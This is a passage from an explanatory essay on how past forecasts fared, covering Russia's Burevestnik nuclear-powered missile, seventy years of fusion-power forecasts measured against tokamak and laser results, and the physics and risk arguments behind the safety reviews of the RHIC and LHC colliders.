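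Russia has revived the idea. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin announced a cruise missile with a small nuclear engine and practically unlimited range, later named Burevestnik. Arms-control analysts counted at least 13 early tests, with only two partial successes. In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. American officials said it happened while a crew was recovering one of the missiles from the water.

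In October 2025 Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik missile had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours on nuclear power. Norway's head of military intelligence confirmed that Russia had launched the missile from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but the distance, the flight time and the reactor's role are Russian claims. The claimed distance and time imply a speed of about 930 km an hour, which is normal for a cruise missile. The distance is several times the range that chemical fuel gives a missile of this kind, so if outside tracking confirmed it, that would be strong evidence that the reactor powered the flight.

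If the Russian account is true, it shows that a reactor can power an uncrewed aircraft with little shielding for hours, which settles the engineering claim for that kind of machine. It would be almost no evidence about aircraft that carry people, because it avoids the problem of shielding them, which defeated every such design, and it would be even weaker evidence about cars. It would also give only narrow support to the claim about use, because a single government wanted a weapon that could approach from any direction and evade missile defences, and it could accept risks of fallout and accident that no airline or motorist would. The reported flight came nearly seventy years after the first dates that the Air Force set for nuclear flight.

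Old forecasts can be hard to score because the result depends on how they are worded. The forecast of 1946 might now count as fulfilled, very late, if it is recorded as "aircraft will fly on nuclear power". But the forecasters plainly meant that nuclear aircraft would carry crews on useful missions, and that forecast still counts as a failure.

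## The experimental record of fusion power

Fusion research has run continuously since the early 1950s, whereas the American nuclear aircraft programme ended before anyone paid for the flight that would have settled the argument. Fusion teams have measured the same three properties of their fuel throughout, so each forecast that gave a date can be compared with what the best machine at the time could do.

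### What the Sun and the bomb proved

By 1955 physicists knew that fusion releases energy. It powers the Sun, and the United States had exploded a thermonuclear device in 1952. So the claim that fusion power was possible was sound, at least in the sense that the laws of nature allow the reaction.

But neither the Sun nor a hydrogen bomb works like a power station. The Sun holds its fuel together by gravity and burns it very slowly. Its core produces roughly 280 watts per cubic metre, about the same as a compost heap, and the Sun is bright only because it is enormous. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion squeezes and heats the fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. A power station has to produce thousands of times more heat per cubic metre than the Sun's core does, without destroying itself.

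The easiest fusion fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen. It needs a temperature of about 150 million °C, ten times that of the Sun's centre. At that heat the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. A solid wall would cool it immediately, so physicists have tried two ways to confine it without one. Magnetic confinement holds a thin plasma in a magnetic field for seconds or longer, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial confinement crushes a pellet of fuel, usually with lasers, so that it burns in the instant before it blows apart.

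In 1955 the main unknown was how fast a plasma in a magnetic field would lose its heat. Physicists could not yet calculate the rate from theory, and they could not infer it from stars or hydrogen bombs.

### The condition for a self-heated plasma

The British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the confinement had to be in a 1955 report that stayed secret until 1957. The derivation below follows *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) and balances the heat that fusion adds to the plasma against the heat the plasma loses.

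A plasma of equal parts deuterium and tritium has *n* nuclei and *n* electrons per cubic metre, all at temperature *T*. Physicists give *T* in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. Each of the *n*/2 deuterium nuclei can fuse with any of the *n*/2 tritium nuclei, so the number of reactions per second in each cubic metre is *n*²⟨σv⟩/4, where ⟨σv⟩ is the reactivity, a measure of how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature.

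Each reaction releases 17.6 MeV. A neutron carries off 14.1 MeV and escapes the magnetic field because it has no charge. The other 3.5 MeV goes to a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, which is charged, so it stays in the plasma and heats the plasma by collisions. The heating is *n*²⟨σv⟩*E*/4, where *E* is 3.5 MeV.

The plasma loses heat in two ways. Its particles hold 3*nT* of thermal energy between them, and the energy confinement time, τ, is the time the plasma would take to leak that much. The leak is therefore 3*nT*/τ. The electrons also give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them, at a rate of *Cn*²√*T*, where *C* is a known constant. The plasma keeps itself hot when the heating equals the losses:

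*n*²⟨σv⟩*E*/4 = 3*nT*/τ + *Cn*²√*T*

Dividing by *n*², solving for *n*τ and multiplying by *T* gives the triple product:

*nT*τ = 3*T*² / (⟨σv⟩*E*/4 − *C*√*T*)

At 14 keV, or 160 million °C, the reactivity is about 2.4 × 10⁻²² m³/s. The alpha term is then 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ keV m³/s and the X-ray term is 0.12 × 10⁻¹⁹ keV m³/s. The numerator is 588 keV², so the required triple product is about 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. Wurzel and Hsu get 2.9 × 10²¹ and find that the requirement is lowest at this temperature. Below 4.3 keV, the X-rays remove more heat than the alphas supply, however good the confinement is. At much higher temperatures, the reactivity no longer rises fast enough to offset the *T*² in the numerator.

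A tokamak might run at 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air. At that density and 14 keV, it would need a confinement time of two seconds, but the first large machines lost their heat in a ten-thousandth of a second.

A plasma that meets this condition has ignited, and its operators can turn the heaters off. A magnetic power station could run without ignition, so physicists also measure the scientific gain, or Q, which is the fusion power divided by the heating power delivered to the plasma. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity and its heaters deliver half of the electricity they draw. For each megawatt of heating, the plant uses two megawatts of electricity and generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts, so it breaks even at a Q of 4. At a Q of 20 it generates 8.4 megawatts and can sell about three-quarters of them. Wurzel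 and Hsu think that practical fusion energy probably needs a Q of at least 20 with magnets, or 100 with lasers, which waste more energy.

### Dated forecasts and what the machines measured

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within twenty years. Probably few of his listeners knew Lawson's figures for the conditions a fusion reactor would need.

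In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, had probably achieved fusion. The machine was giving off neutrons, as fusing deuterium should. According to Fumento, the project's director, John Cockcroft, was 90% certain of the result. The team withdrew the claim within months. Unstable electric fields had accelerated a few nuclei to high speed, and these had produced the neutrons. The bulk of the plasma was far too cold to produce them. Later figures for ZETA give a temperature of about one million degrees and a triple product about three million times too small.

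Instabilities dominated the next decade. A plasma in a magnetic field bends and kinks, and small disturbances can grow until the plasma touches the wall. In 1969 the American Model C, a different kind of ring, held its heat for only a ten-thousandth of a second, no longer than ZETA had twelve years earlier. The Soviet T-3 tokamak held its heat thirty times longer that year, and laboratories elsewhere soon turned to tokamaks.

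The next forecast came in February 1968, just before the T-3 result, from David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT. He thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, between about 1993 and 2003. Temming reprints his prediction in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. In 1971 Richard Post, a fusion physicist at Livermore in California, drew a chart that pointed to 1990.

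*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the results of the experiments, and the table shows a selection.

| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV s per m³) | Times short of 2.9 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3,200,000 |
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 |
| PLT, United States | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 900 |
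| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 |
| JET, Europe | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 5 |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 |
| JET, Europe | 2023 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 21 |

The record for plasma performance doubled about every 20 months for 26 years, from T-3 to TFTR. Rose and Post were right to expect fast progress in the physics, since the plasmas of the early 1990s were some 30,000 times better than T-3's. But no power station followed, nor did any machine that produced more fusion power than it took in as heat.

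The last column makes TFTR look closer to ignition than it was. Its plasma was at 43 keV, far hotter than the optimum, and at that temperature the equation above gives a required triple product of about 8 × 10²¹. The record shot reached about a tenth of that. Wurzel and Hsu therefore warn readers to check the temperature behind any claimed triple product.

The American plan of 1976 was the most careful of the early forecasts. The Energy Research and Development Administration, the agency then in charge, estimated what five levels of spending would achieve. At the highest level, a demonstration plant would be running in 1990, and at the next three, in 1993, 1998 or 2005. At the lowest, which roughly continued the existing budget, the planners expected no plant. Four years later, as Fumento recounts, President Carter signed a law that made a demonstration plant at the turn of the century a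 national goal. Congress never provided enough money to meet that goal.

By then the main obstacle was turbulence. Small eddies in the plasma carry heat outwards much faster than ordinary collisions would. In the early 1980s teams on several tokamaks found that the confinement time fell as they turned up the heating, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the power. Extrapolations from weakly heated machines had therefore been too optimistic. In 1982 a German team found a partial remedy, an operating state called H-mode, in which turbulence at the plasma's edge dies down and the confinement time roughly doubles. The other remedy was to build larger machines, since heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, but these cost more.

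In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) offers a rule for such forecasts based on sixty years in plasma physics. The reactor was ten years away when the programme was ten years old, he writes, and twenty years away when it was twenty. The published dates don't fit this rule very well, though it may match the briefings he heard. The old joke that fusion is always thirty years away summarises them better. Bhabha forecast twenty years when serious research was about four years old, and Rose forecast 25 to 35 when it was 17. In 1976, after a quarter of a century of research, planners' estimates ranged from 14 years to never.

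### JET and the limits of the 1990s machines

TFTR, at Princeton, and JET, a European machine in Oxfordshire, were the first large tokamaks to burn deuterium and tritium together. TFTR produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power in 1994, and its best gain was 0.27. In 1997 JET produced 16 megawatts with about 24 megawatts of heating. Wurzel and Hsu give its gain as 0.64, which no magnetic machine has exceeded.

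JET later ran for longer at lower gain. One shot in 2021 released 59 megajoules at a gain of 0.33, and another in 2023 released 69 megajoules at a gain of 0.37. The 2023 shot set a record for fusion energy from a single magnetic experiment, releasing about as much energy as burning two litres of petrol. In both campaigns the team was practising long pulses for ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in southern France, and not trying to set a record gain. JET shut down at the end of 2023.

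Windridge (2018), in *Nuclear fusion*, recalls that in December 1988 Paul Thomas of JET and Mike Key of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory said the next generation of experiments should be able to show ignition. Thirty years later, Thomas told her that most of the planned machines had "either come to nothing or are substantially delayed". He thought people had underestimated the scale of the work and the difficulty of paying for it. Designers had also proposed compact tokamaks with very strong magnetic fields, such as the Italian IGNITOR, but many in the field judged them riskier, and the money went to ITER.

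### The laser shots at Livermore

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore was the first machine to get more fusion energy out of a target than it put in. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can that holds a fuel pellet. The can gives off X-rays, which blast away the pellet's surface and drive the rest inwards. In the model that Wurzel and Hsu use, only about 0.6% of the laser energy heats the hot spot at the pellet's centre. A laser machine of this kind therefore has to ignite the fuel to reach a gain of 1, whereas a tokamak can get there without ignition.

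In 2017, Fumento treated the National Ignition Facility (NIF) as another disappointment. Its builders had promised to open it in 2003 for about $1 billion, but it cost at least $4 billion. They planned to achieve ignition in 2010, then in 2012. A record shot in 2013 released 14 kilojoules from 1.8 megajoules of laser light. In 2016, the US Department of Energy said the question was now whether NIF could achieve ignition in its current form, rather than when it would.

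The National Ignition Facility (NIF) reached a gain of about 0.7 in August 2021. On 5 December 2022, it released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 1.5. The highest gain in Wurzel and Hsu's survey is 4.13, from April 2025. Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion institute, says in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that NIF has now ignited fuel ten times. If the December 2022 shot counts as what Bhabha had in mind, his forecast came true 47 years late.

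Those gains compare fusion energy with the light that reaches the target. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid to make that light, according to officials who spoke to reporters in 2022. The December 2022 shot returned about 1% of that grid energy, and the April 2025 shot about 3%. A plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would need 750 megajoules of fusion energy from each shot just to recharge such lasers, nearly ninety times the best result so far. Newer laser designs waste much less energy, and at 10% efficiency the gain needed to break even would fall to about 25.

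A power plant would also have to fire much more often than NIF. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California told Gizmodo that NIF fires one to three times a day and that a plant would need about ten shots a second, which is at least about 300,000 times as many. Each shot would need a near-perfect pellet that a factory could make cheaply. Ma points out that the government built NIF to supply data for national security, not to be efficient. The December 2022 shot proved that a laboratory can get net gain from a fusion target, but it is very little evidence about the cost or reliability of a plant.

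### ITER in late 2026

ITER grew out of a meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. Its designers intend it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, but it will not generate electricity.

ITER's assembly has recently gone well. Workers lower the nine sections of its steel chamber into a pit with their magnets attached. The sixth went in at the end of July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). The last section arrived in October (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). The seventh went in on 25 and 26 November with under 5 cm of clearance on each side (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026), and the remaining two should follow by the second quarter of 2027.

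But this work is ahead of a schedule that managers relaxed in 2024. Under that schedule, ITER will start research with hydrogen and deuterium in 2034, reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and burn deuterium and tritium in 2039. The last date is four years later than in the 2016 plan, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The first plasma has slipped much further, since earlier plans put it in 2020 and then in 2025. If the new dates hold, ITER will first burn deuterium and tritium 54 years after the summit.

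Part of the recent delay came from cooling pipes. In late 2021, tests found a helium leak in the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. Engineers traced it to cracks up to 2.2 mm deep, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*. The cracks were caused by stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left over from silver plating. The project replaced some 23 km of cooling pipe and lifted out a section it had already installed. The newspaper puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion. The cracks had nothing to do with plasma, and the triple product could not have predicted them.

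### SPARC, other companies and China

The best-funded private project is SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building near Boston. It revives the compact, high-field approach of the 1980s with a new superconducting tape that works in much stronger fields. The plasma pressure that a field can hold rises with the square of the field's strength, and fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so doubling the field can give up to sixteen times the power from the same volume. SPARC's main field is 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 tesla for ITER.

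The company has good evidence that its magnets work. According to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post by its head of content, early outside reviewers expected the plasma to work and doubted the magnets most. The company tested a large prototype magnet in 2021 and has now tested 13 of the main production magnets, with consistent results. SPARC is designed for a gain above 10, so it could miss that target and still exceed 1. The design values listed by Wurzel and Hsu imply a triple product of about 6 × 10²¹, eight times the tokamak record. This is a projection, and turbulence has made earlier projections wrong.

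SPARC's dates have also moved. In 2021 the company was aiming for 2025. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that in July 2026 the chief executive said the machine was about 80% complete and gave no new date. Shankland wrote in August that operation would begin in the "coming months", starting with low-power plasmas well short of net gain. In January the company's marketing chief, Joe Paluska, had said that fusion was two years away rather than thirty, since SPARC would switch on in 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *The 'Power Move'*, 2026). But the thirty years in the joke end with power on the grid, which SPARC will not supply.

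Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to sell power from ARC, a plant it plans to build in Virginia. The company says ARC will turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of net electricity, and could do so in the early 2030s (Commonwealth Fusion Systems 2026). Google has agreed to buy half the output. Five peer-reviewed papers, written mostly by university researchers, support the physics of the design, but they rely on simulations and leave some questions to be tested in SPARC.

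The International Atomic Energy Agency's database listed 116 public and 66 private fusion projects in February 2026, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire : les startups privées sont-elles en train de doubler ITER ?*. The same article reports that the American company Helion had just become the first private firm to show measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, at 150 million °C. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. The temperature is suitable, but how close such a plasma is to useful gain also depends on its density and confinement time.

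Most private firms have chosen designs with weaker results than tokamaks because they expect those designs to be cheaper to build and easier to sell. In Wurzel and Hsu's tables, Zap Energy's best plasma falls short of the ignition figure by a factor of about 2,400, and TAE Technologies' by about 12,000. These firms are counting on easier engineering to make up for harder physics, so their dates deserve less trust than SPARC's. Lockheed Martin said in 2014 that it would have a working compact reactor in about ten years, but by 2017, according to Fumento, it had got little further than an early experiment.

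In China the state pays for much of the work. Power Magazine estimates public and government-directed investment at between $6.5 billion and $13 billion, and officials want an industrial prototype by 2035. In January 2025 the EAST tokamak in Hefei held a plasma in H-mode for 1,066 seconds, a record at the time, though at conditions far from ignition. BEST, a newer machine in the same city, will burn deuterium and tritium. As of 2025, its builders aimed to finish it by the end of 2027. Japan and Europe are preparing JT-60SA, the largest tokamak now operating, for a six-month campaign from the end of 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *The world's largest operating tokamak, JT-60SA, has begun integrated commissioning*. Its main purpose is to supply data for ITER and later reactors.

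### Tritium and materials

A machine with a high gain would still have to make its own tritium. A plant with 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power, like ARC, would burn about 60 kg of it in a year of continuous running. Tritium has a half-life of twelve years, so almost none occurs naturally, and the world's civilian stock, mostly a by-product of heavy-water fission reactors, is a few tens of kilograms. Designers plan to surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons are always lost, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can give off two neutrons for each one they absorb. Gleason told Gizmodo that nobody has yet bred and recycled tritium at the rates a plant would need.

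The same neutrons carry four-fifths of the energy. They knock atoms out of place in the surrounding steel, and parts that face the plasma must also withstand intense heat for years. Gleason calls materials the biggest obstacle. Shutaro Takeda, a fusion researcher at Kyoto University who in 2023 reviewed 45 published estimates of when fusion would arrive, thinks the hardest problem is now making all the systems work together. Both work on these problems professionally, which may bias their rankings, but ITER's cracked pipes support their views.

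### Too little money or too much difficulty

People in the field often blame funding. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that too little money has crippled fusion and that many researchers who left in the lean years never came back. Windridge thinks political will never matched the scientists' ambitions. She recalls that in 1988 Britain cut its fusion budget by a quarter over three years and protected only its share of JET.

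The American plan of 1976 is the best evidence for their view. Congress kept spending on magnetic fusion near the plan's lowest level until the mid-1980s and then cut it. By the late 1990s the budget, after inflation, was less than half what it had been in 1978. The planners had said that the lowest level would never produce a plant, and it didn't. The planners' dates of 1990 to 2005 depended on money that Congress didn't provide, so it would be unfair to count them as failures like Bhabha's. The record for the triple product also fits this account. The last large tokamaks of that generation opened in the mid-1980s, and the record stopped rising in 1995, once their teams had got most of what they could out of them.

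The plan was underfunded, but it would probably have missed 1990 even with full funding. When the planners set their dates, the best tokamak was 900 times short of ignition, and nobody yet knew how badly strong heating would damage confinement. With a bigger budget, researchers would have found that problem sooner, but they would also have built machines designed on the wrong assumption. The superconducting tape that SPARC depends on did not exist yet.

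Governments that did spend heavily ran into difficulties they had not planned for. NIF cost four times its original estimate, and it reached ignition a decade after its target date because the simulations had been too optimistic. Real pellets imploded unevenly, and cold material mixed into the hot spot. Between 2013 and 2025 the energy released per shot rose about 600-fold while the laser energy rose by only 15%, so most of the improvement came from better design of the target and the pulse. ITER's estimated cost had already quadrupled, to €20 billion, before cracks were found in its components.

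Technical difficulty best explains the early missed forecasts. American fusion budgets grew through most of the 1970s, so Bhabha's date passed while funding was rising and physicists were still learning why plasmas leak. Shortage of money explains more of the long gap after 1995. But a forecast of fusion power by a certain year assumes that somebody will want it enough to pay for the work, so a funding shortage is part of the forecast's error. For most of the period, governments had less need for fusion because they had coal, gas and uranium. Fumento makes a similar point when he calls fusion an orphan of necessity.

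Turchi suggests how the two causes reinforce each other. People once joked that electric rocket engines, like fusion, were always thirty years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Engineers could build and test small engines quickly and cheaply, so each failure delayed them only briefly. In fusion, getting each new answer has tended to require a bigger machine, which takes decades to fund and build, and a mistake in it causes years of delay.

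SPARC will partly test whether slow and expensive experiments were the main reason fusion progress slowed after 1995, because private investors have put $4 billion into its builder and the machine is small enough to finish in several years. If it passes a gain of 1 soon after it starts, that explanation is probably right. If it runs for a decade below its predicted performance, as NIF did, physicists will have underestimated the problem again.

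## Theoretical safety reviews of particle colliders

Particle colliders drive two beams of protons or heavier nuclei into each other at almost the speed of light. Two of them have caused public alarm that they might destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, first switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Fusion researchers learned how wrong their forecasts were by building the next machine and measuring its plasma, but that would be too dangerous a way to test whether a machine can destroy the Earth, so physicists have had to settle such fears on paper.

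A particle collision involves little energy by everyday standards, but concentrates it in a tiny volume. In 1999 Brookhaven asked four physicists whether this could be dangerous. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, notes that if total energy were what mattered, hitting a fastball would be more dangerous than a collision in the collider. It examines three ways a collision might cause a disaster.

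### Decay of the vacuum

Physicists treat empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice. Its present state may not be the one with the lowest energy. If a lower-energy state exists, a violent enough disturbance might create a small bubble of it. Converting ordinary space to that state releases energy, but forming the bubble's wall takes energy, so a bubble below a critical size would shrink and vanish, while a larger one would keep growing. Its wall would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

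This could happen only if a lower-energy state exists and a collision can make a large enough bubble of it. A lower state has become more plausible since 1999. After CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012, calculations from the measured particle masses suggested that the present vacuum is probably not the lowest state, although left alone it should last far longer than the current age of the universe. Jaffe and colleagues thought that making a bubble would take much higher energy densities than RHIC could supply, but admitted that theory alone could not give a compelling limit.

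### Strangelets

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A third type, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays, but this may change under enormous pressure, as inside a neutron star. Identical quarks cannot share the same state, so squeezing up and down quarks together forces them into high-energy states, and some can lower their energy by turning strange. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the resulting strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei even without pressure. Ordinary nuclei would still survive, because many of their quarks would have to turn strange at once.

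In the feared sequence, a collision makes a negatively charged strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. The strangelet attracts a positively charged nucleus and absorbs it. Some of the absorbed quarks turn into strange quarks, the strangelet's charge becomes negative again, and it attracts another nucleus. This would repeat until the whole Earth had become a small, very dense ball.

Jaffe and colleagues doubted every condition required for this to happen. Strange matter must be stable without pressure, but searches in ordinary materials, in the sky and at accelerators had found none. Collisions can make only small lumps, so these must last long enough to do harm, but surface effects make small lumps less stable, as they do light nuclei. A collision must also be able to make a lump, but theory and data indicated that the chance falls steeply with the lump's mass and that lower-energy machines,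 which had already run, were more likely to make one than RHIC.

Finally, the strangelet must be negatively charged, because a positive one repels nuclei. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have no net charge, but strange quarks are heavier, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them and be positive. A stronger force between quarks could favour strange ones and make the strangelet negative, but the same force pushes quarks apart, which makes the stability requirement harder to meet.

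### Stable black holes

A black hole forms when enough mass or energy occupies a small enough space. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that a RHIC collision reaches 10⁻²² on a scale where a black hole needs 1. Their estimate assumes gravity follows its familiar law down to the smallest distances. In 1998 theorists had proposed that space might have extra dimensions, curled up too small to see, into which gravity spreads. Gravity would then be much stronger at short range than anyone had measured, and two quarks colliding at the LHC might form a black hole.

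A microscopic black hole made in a collider should disappear almost at once. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes radiate, which gives one this small an expected lifetime of about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nearly all physicists accept this result, though no experiment has confirmed it directly. For a collider to produce a dangerous black hole, extra dimensions of a suitable size would have to exist, Hawking would have to be wrong, and the black hole would have to stay inside the Earth and grow fast enough to do harm.

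### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

Cosmic rays are protons and nuclei that arrive from space, some with far more energy than any collider can provide. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to argue that colliders could not trigger vacuum decay. The cosmic-ray argument is that comparable collisions have already happened many times in nature without disaster. Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ such collisions of heavy nuclei had taken place in the region of space and time from which a bubble of decayed vacuum could have reached us by now.

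Jaffe and colleagues updated this estimate. RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If 10⁴⁷ collisions triggered nothing, the chance that 2 × 10¹¹ more will trigger anything is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. That limit is for iron nuclei. Gold and similar nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer among cosmic rays, and both colliding nuclei must be gold, so the limit weakens by a factor of 10¹⁰, to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. This is still so small that an error of many powers of ten would not change the conclusion.

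*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) made the same comparison for the LHC. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a proton at rest needs an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision, and more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least that energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on Earth, and about a billion on the Sun, which has a larger surface.

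The comparison with cosmic rays has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever the collision makes carries the cosmic ray's momentum. A product with a mass of 14 TeV, the heaviest an LHC collision could make (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts), would have a total energy about 7,000 times its rest energy and would cross the Earth in four hundredths of a second. In a collider, two beams with equal and opposite momentum meet, so the product may be almost at rest. A dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray might therefore pass harmlessly through the planet, while the same particle made in a collider might stay and grow.

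The gap matters a great deal for strangelets and black holes but not for vacuum decay, because a bubble would expand whether or not the collision that made it was moving.

### Evidence from the Moon and from supernovae

To assess the risk from strangelets, physicists first considered the Moon, which has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its rocks directly. Those rocks contain iron and traces of heavier elements. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ energetic collisions of iron with iron have occurred there in five billion years. If any of them had left a dangerous strangelet at rest on the surface, it would have turned the Moon into strange matter by now.

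Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number would give a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but RHIC's collisions are more energetic and use gold, and strangelets made on the Moon would be moving fast, so many might break up before they stopped. Allowing for these differences, the published limits for ten years of running range from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used the rate of supernovae to estimate an upper limit on the risk that RHIC would produce a dangerous strangelet. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in interstellar space, as particles do in a collider, and any strangelet they made would be moving slowly. Magnetic fields would slow it further, and gas clouds would carry it into a newly forming star. A dangerous strangelet would then convert the star to strange matter in an event resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per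 thousand years in each galaxy, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. They concluded that the risk from RHIC was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

Both limits have loopholes. The lunar limit is not useful if strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest relative to the collision. The supernova limit fails if strangelets survive for more than about a ten-millionth of a second but then decay, because they would vanish in space long before reaching a star but could still do harm at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues considered these assumptions contrived. They correctly added that strangelets that these limits don't rule out are no easier to make.

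### Kent and the meaning of safe

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found the limits on the risk much less reassuring than the people who published them did. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied each limit by the six billion people then alive to get the expected number of deaths if the true risk were as high as the limit allowed.

| Evidence and assumptions | Highest risk in ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
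|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| Supernovae, quick destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae, destruction over up to a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Dar and his colleagues had said their result showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, multiplied by 500 million years, is 1, so it was compatible with the near-certain destruction of the Earth within that period. The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar mistake in the first version of their review, where they wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase, tightened their limits tenfold to those in the table, and declined to say what risk would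 be acceptable.

Kent later guessed that these able physicists had mistaken strong evidence against a near-certain disaster for strong evidence against much smaller risks. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the Moon would have received about one dangerous strangelet and would have survived with a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size. Excluding a risk with 95% confidence would require an expected three strangelets, so every lunar limit in the table is three times weaker at that confidence level.

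He also proposed a standard for acceptable risk. Britain's radiation protection board wanted the yearly risk from a nuclear waste site to be below one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same caution to an accident that would kill everyone gives a yearly limit of about 10⁻¹⁵, and counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²². None of the upper bounds on the risk that physicists had derived from the Moon or from supernovae came close to meeting this standard.

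De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the upper limit on the risk by the world's population. He had a point, since the true risk may be zero. Kent agreed that the theoretical case against strangelets was convincing, but objected that the public had been told the limits alone were enough. Others at the laboratories proposed accepting an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that people don't usually accept an avoidable risk because a larger unavoidable one exists. He was plainly right that the limits alone did not justify the word "safe".

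The correction reached few people. Kent believed that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the original text, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the law professor Johnson (2016) reports that Brookhaven later upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without any new safety assessment. He contrasts this with the practice of American regulators, who often act when a private company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

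### The selection effect

In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a deeper problem. Even if cosmic rays often triggered vacuum decay or destroyed planets, observers in the few places that had been lucky so far would find their planet intact and conclude that such disasters must be rare. Because people could not have observed their own destruction, the Earth's survival is weak evidence about how likely that destruction was.

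This objection is strongest against Hut and Rees's original argument, because no observer would survive vacuum decay. It is much weaker against evidence from other bodies. If cosmic rays could turn stars into strange matter, observers on a surviving planet would still see other stars exploding.

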